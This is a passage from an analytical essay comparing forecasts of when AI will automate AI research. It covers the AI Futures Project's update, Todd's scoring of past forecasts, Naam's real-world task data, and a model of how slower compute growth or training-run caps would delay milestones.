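Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. In his inputs, uplift starts at 2x in August and the excess doubles every 5 months, which gives 2.5x by November. If research labour as a whole gained as much as coding did, the same rough formula gives an overall acceleration of only 1.3x. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had similarly predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Lifland and colleagues considered whether different settings or changes to the model's structure could explain the miss, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

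They then forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the self-reported gain in labour exponentially | mid-2028 |
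| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method simulates many possible futures with different settings and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update, offer some independent support for taste at that level, since Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 moves the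 date later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the runs that meet this requirement than in most of the others.

The filter depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 in 100 runs pass it. If METR's estimate was surprising because the model's structure was wrong, these runs match the present for the wrong reasons and may be a poor guide to 2027.

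Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also say that self-reported gains may be too high. But most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would bring the dates forward.

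A larger doubt is about the 1.7x figure itself, which the forecasts treat as an observation although it is an uncertain estimate. METR said that a total acceleration of 1.3x would not be surprising. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the AI-driven part would be 1.24x, which is about what the August inputs imply. If AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the AI-driven part of METR's 1.9x would be 1.4x. The agreement among the methods doesn't settle this, since several of them rely on Anthropic's own measurements or its employees' reports.

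### Slower forecasts

thezvi, whose full name is Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks the group has moved in the right direction but too far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the field still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

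Many forecasts that look contradictory are about different things:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | under 50% in 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | median 2040 |
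| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | median 2043 |
| GATE, 2025 | Full automation | in decades |

Halstead has since joined the others in expecting superhuman researchers in 2027, so his August figures mostly show how much one report changed his mind. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts are based on software growth rates that now look too low. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the usual range for AGI as the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect current methods to fail.

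The strongest recent evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models could complete tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

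A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every five months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about two years. If the gap widened, the lag would be longer.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's data are stronger evidence against forecasts based on time horizons than against the November update, which relies mainly on measures of research speed. The data still support METR's warning that progress on checkable tasks might not extend to messy ones.

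Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The two positions are partly compatible, since better AI may be why Anthropic spent more on research compute.

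### How recent forecasts have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The scores include his own:

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
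| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months would have been about right for the next six to eighteen months.

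The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the solution. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's explanation is that capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, although benchmark scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%.

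The AI 2027 scenario did comparatively well. In August, the AI 2027 team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but the pace varied widely between predictions. When an earlier grading put it at 65%, Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's boost to research was, by the team's own estimate, only 17% of what they had predicted. Three months after the August grading, the same group read METR's report as putting the AI-driven acceleration 5 months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is also ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

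Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the slower trend from before 2024. They are weaker evidence about the date of transformative AI, because they mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or total economic output by now, and they were right. Someone could therefore have underestimated progress on every benchmark and still have a reasonable forecast for AI's effect on the world.

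The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding years later than the old model had. By the following spring, it had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His estimate hardly changed in August. That month, Lifland judged an old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder to have been better than the December 2028 date that the group's model gave at the time. The November update then moved the group's dates for superhuman researchers much earlier. Some of these changes reflect real news, but a forecast that moves by years after one report can easily move back after another.

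### If compute grows more slowly

The forecasts above concentrate on AI speeding up its own development. Whitfill and colleagues examine the opposite possibility, that slower growth in compute would slow software as well. They assume that experiment compute E is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Software efficiency S then grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

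where β measures how much harder new ideas get to find and λ how much extra compute helps. As in the standard model of research, the growth rates of software efficiency and research input settle into a fixed ratio. In the long run,

$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

If experiment compute and training compute both grow at the rate g, and time horizon is proportional to effective compute to the power η, the horizon grows at the rate

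$$h = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. Software progress takes time to adjust, but at recent growth rates half of the adjustment takes only months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models they had used to estimate η. If η is constant, time horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

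The largest models fell slightly below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same data, so the large models had less data per parameter than the small ones. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The result supports the assumption that η is constant. It doesn't test whether software progress depends on compute, because the methods within each family hardly change. The line would be just as straight if algorithms came entirely from researchers' ideas and took little compute to develop. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive even for the constant slope, because it comes from only two families.

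They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be 7 years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would come one year late, and one due four years later would come four years late.

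The delays are more useful than the dates, which start from data up to 2025, when time horizons were doubling every 7 months. The theory also assumes that no software intelligence explosion occurs. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until one begins. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that little changes if growth in staff slows along with growth in compute. That is plausible for people, since the same investors pay for staff and compute. But AI labour could keep growing when hiring stops, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

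A worked example shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. With compute growing 5x a year and software improving 3x, the wait is 5.1 years. Now halve the growth rate of compute on a log scale, so that it grows √5, or about 2.2x, a year. If software keeps its pace, the wait is

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\tfrac12\ln 5 + \ln 3} = \frac{13.8}{0.80 + 1.10} \approx 7.3 \text{ years}.$$

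If software slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, it is

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\tfrac12\ln 5 + \tfrac12\ln 3} = \frac{13.8}{0.80 + 0.55} \approx 10.2 \text{ years}.$$

The same slowdown in compute therefore adds about two years to the wait in one case and five in the other. The delay falls in between if research labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model. With those weights, if staff numbers keep growing 2.5x a year and research compute slows as much as training compute, software improves about 2.2x a year and the wait is 8.7 years. Keeping the wait at the original 5.1 years would require software to improve 6.7x a year, which would probably take a large contribution from AI.

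### What a cap on training runs would do

The same arithmetic can test the claim that a legal cap on the size of training runs would only double timelines. Suppose the cap freezes training compute at today's level, while software improves as before. The wait grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\ln g_C}{\ln g_S},$$

which equals 2 only if compute and software would otherwise have grown equally fast. With compute at 5x and software at 3x, the factor is 2.5, and the wait rises from 5.1 years to 12.6. If software improves 10x a year with or without the cap, the factor is 1.7.

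The claim also assumes that the cap leaves software progress alone. Scale-dependent innovations stop becoming more valuable when training runs stop growing. In Forethought's calculation, holding training compute fixed roughly halved the log growth rate of software efficiency. Faster research by AI systems would work in the other direction. For the million-fold gap, these possibilities give very different waits:

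| Software progress under the cap | Wait |
|---|---|
| Slows to 1.7x a year, half its former log rate | 25 years |
| Continues at 3x a year | 12.6 years |
| Speeds up to 10x a year | 6.0 years |

The law's effect also depends on which compute it limits. A cap on individual training runs would leave developers free to buy more chips for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, software would then keep improving at its old rate, because it depends on experiment compute. It might even improve faster if researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of a frontier run, because the cap would stop those experiments from needing more compute, and a growing stock of chips could run more of them each year. If the law instead limited all research compute, growth in software efficiency would, under the same theory, gradually fall towards zero.

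A cap set well above today's largest run would have less effect. If the cap were 100 times the size of that run, developers increasing their compute 5x a year would take 2.9 years to reach it. By then, effective compute would have grown about 2,300-fold. Software progress alone, at 3x a year, would take another 5.5 years to close the rest of the gap. The total wait would be 8.4 years, 1.6 times as long as without a cap.

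A temporary cap might not delay the milestone at all. Suppose training compute stays frozen for five years while developers keep buying chips at the old rate and software keeps improving. When the cap ends, they can train with 3,125 times as much compute and 243 times better software, a combined gain of about 760,000-fold. A single training run could then close most of the million-fold gap. The cap would cause a lasting delay only if it also slowed software progress or discouraged developers from buying the chips.
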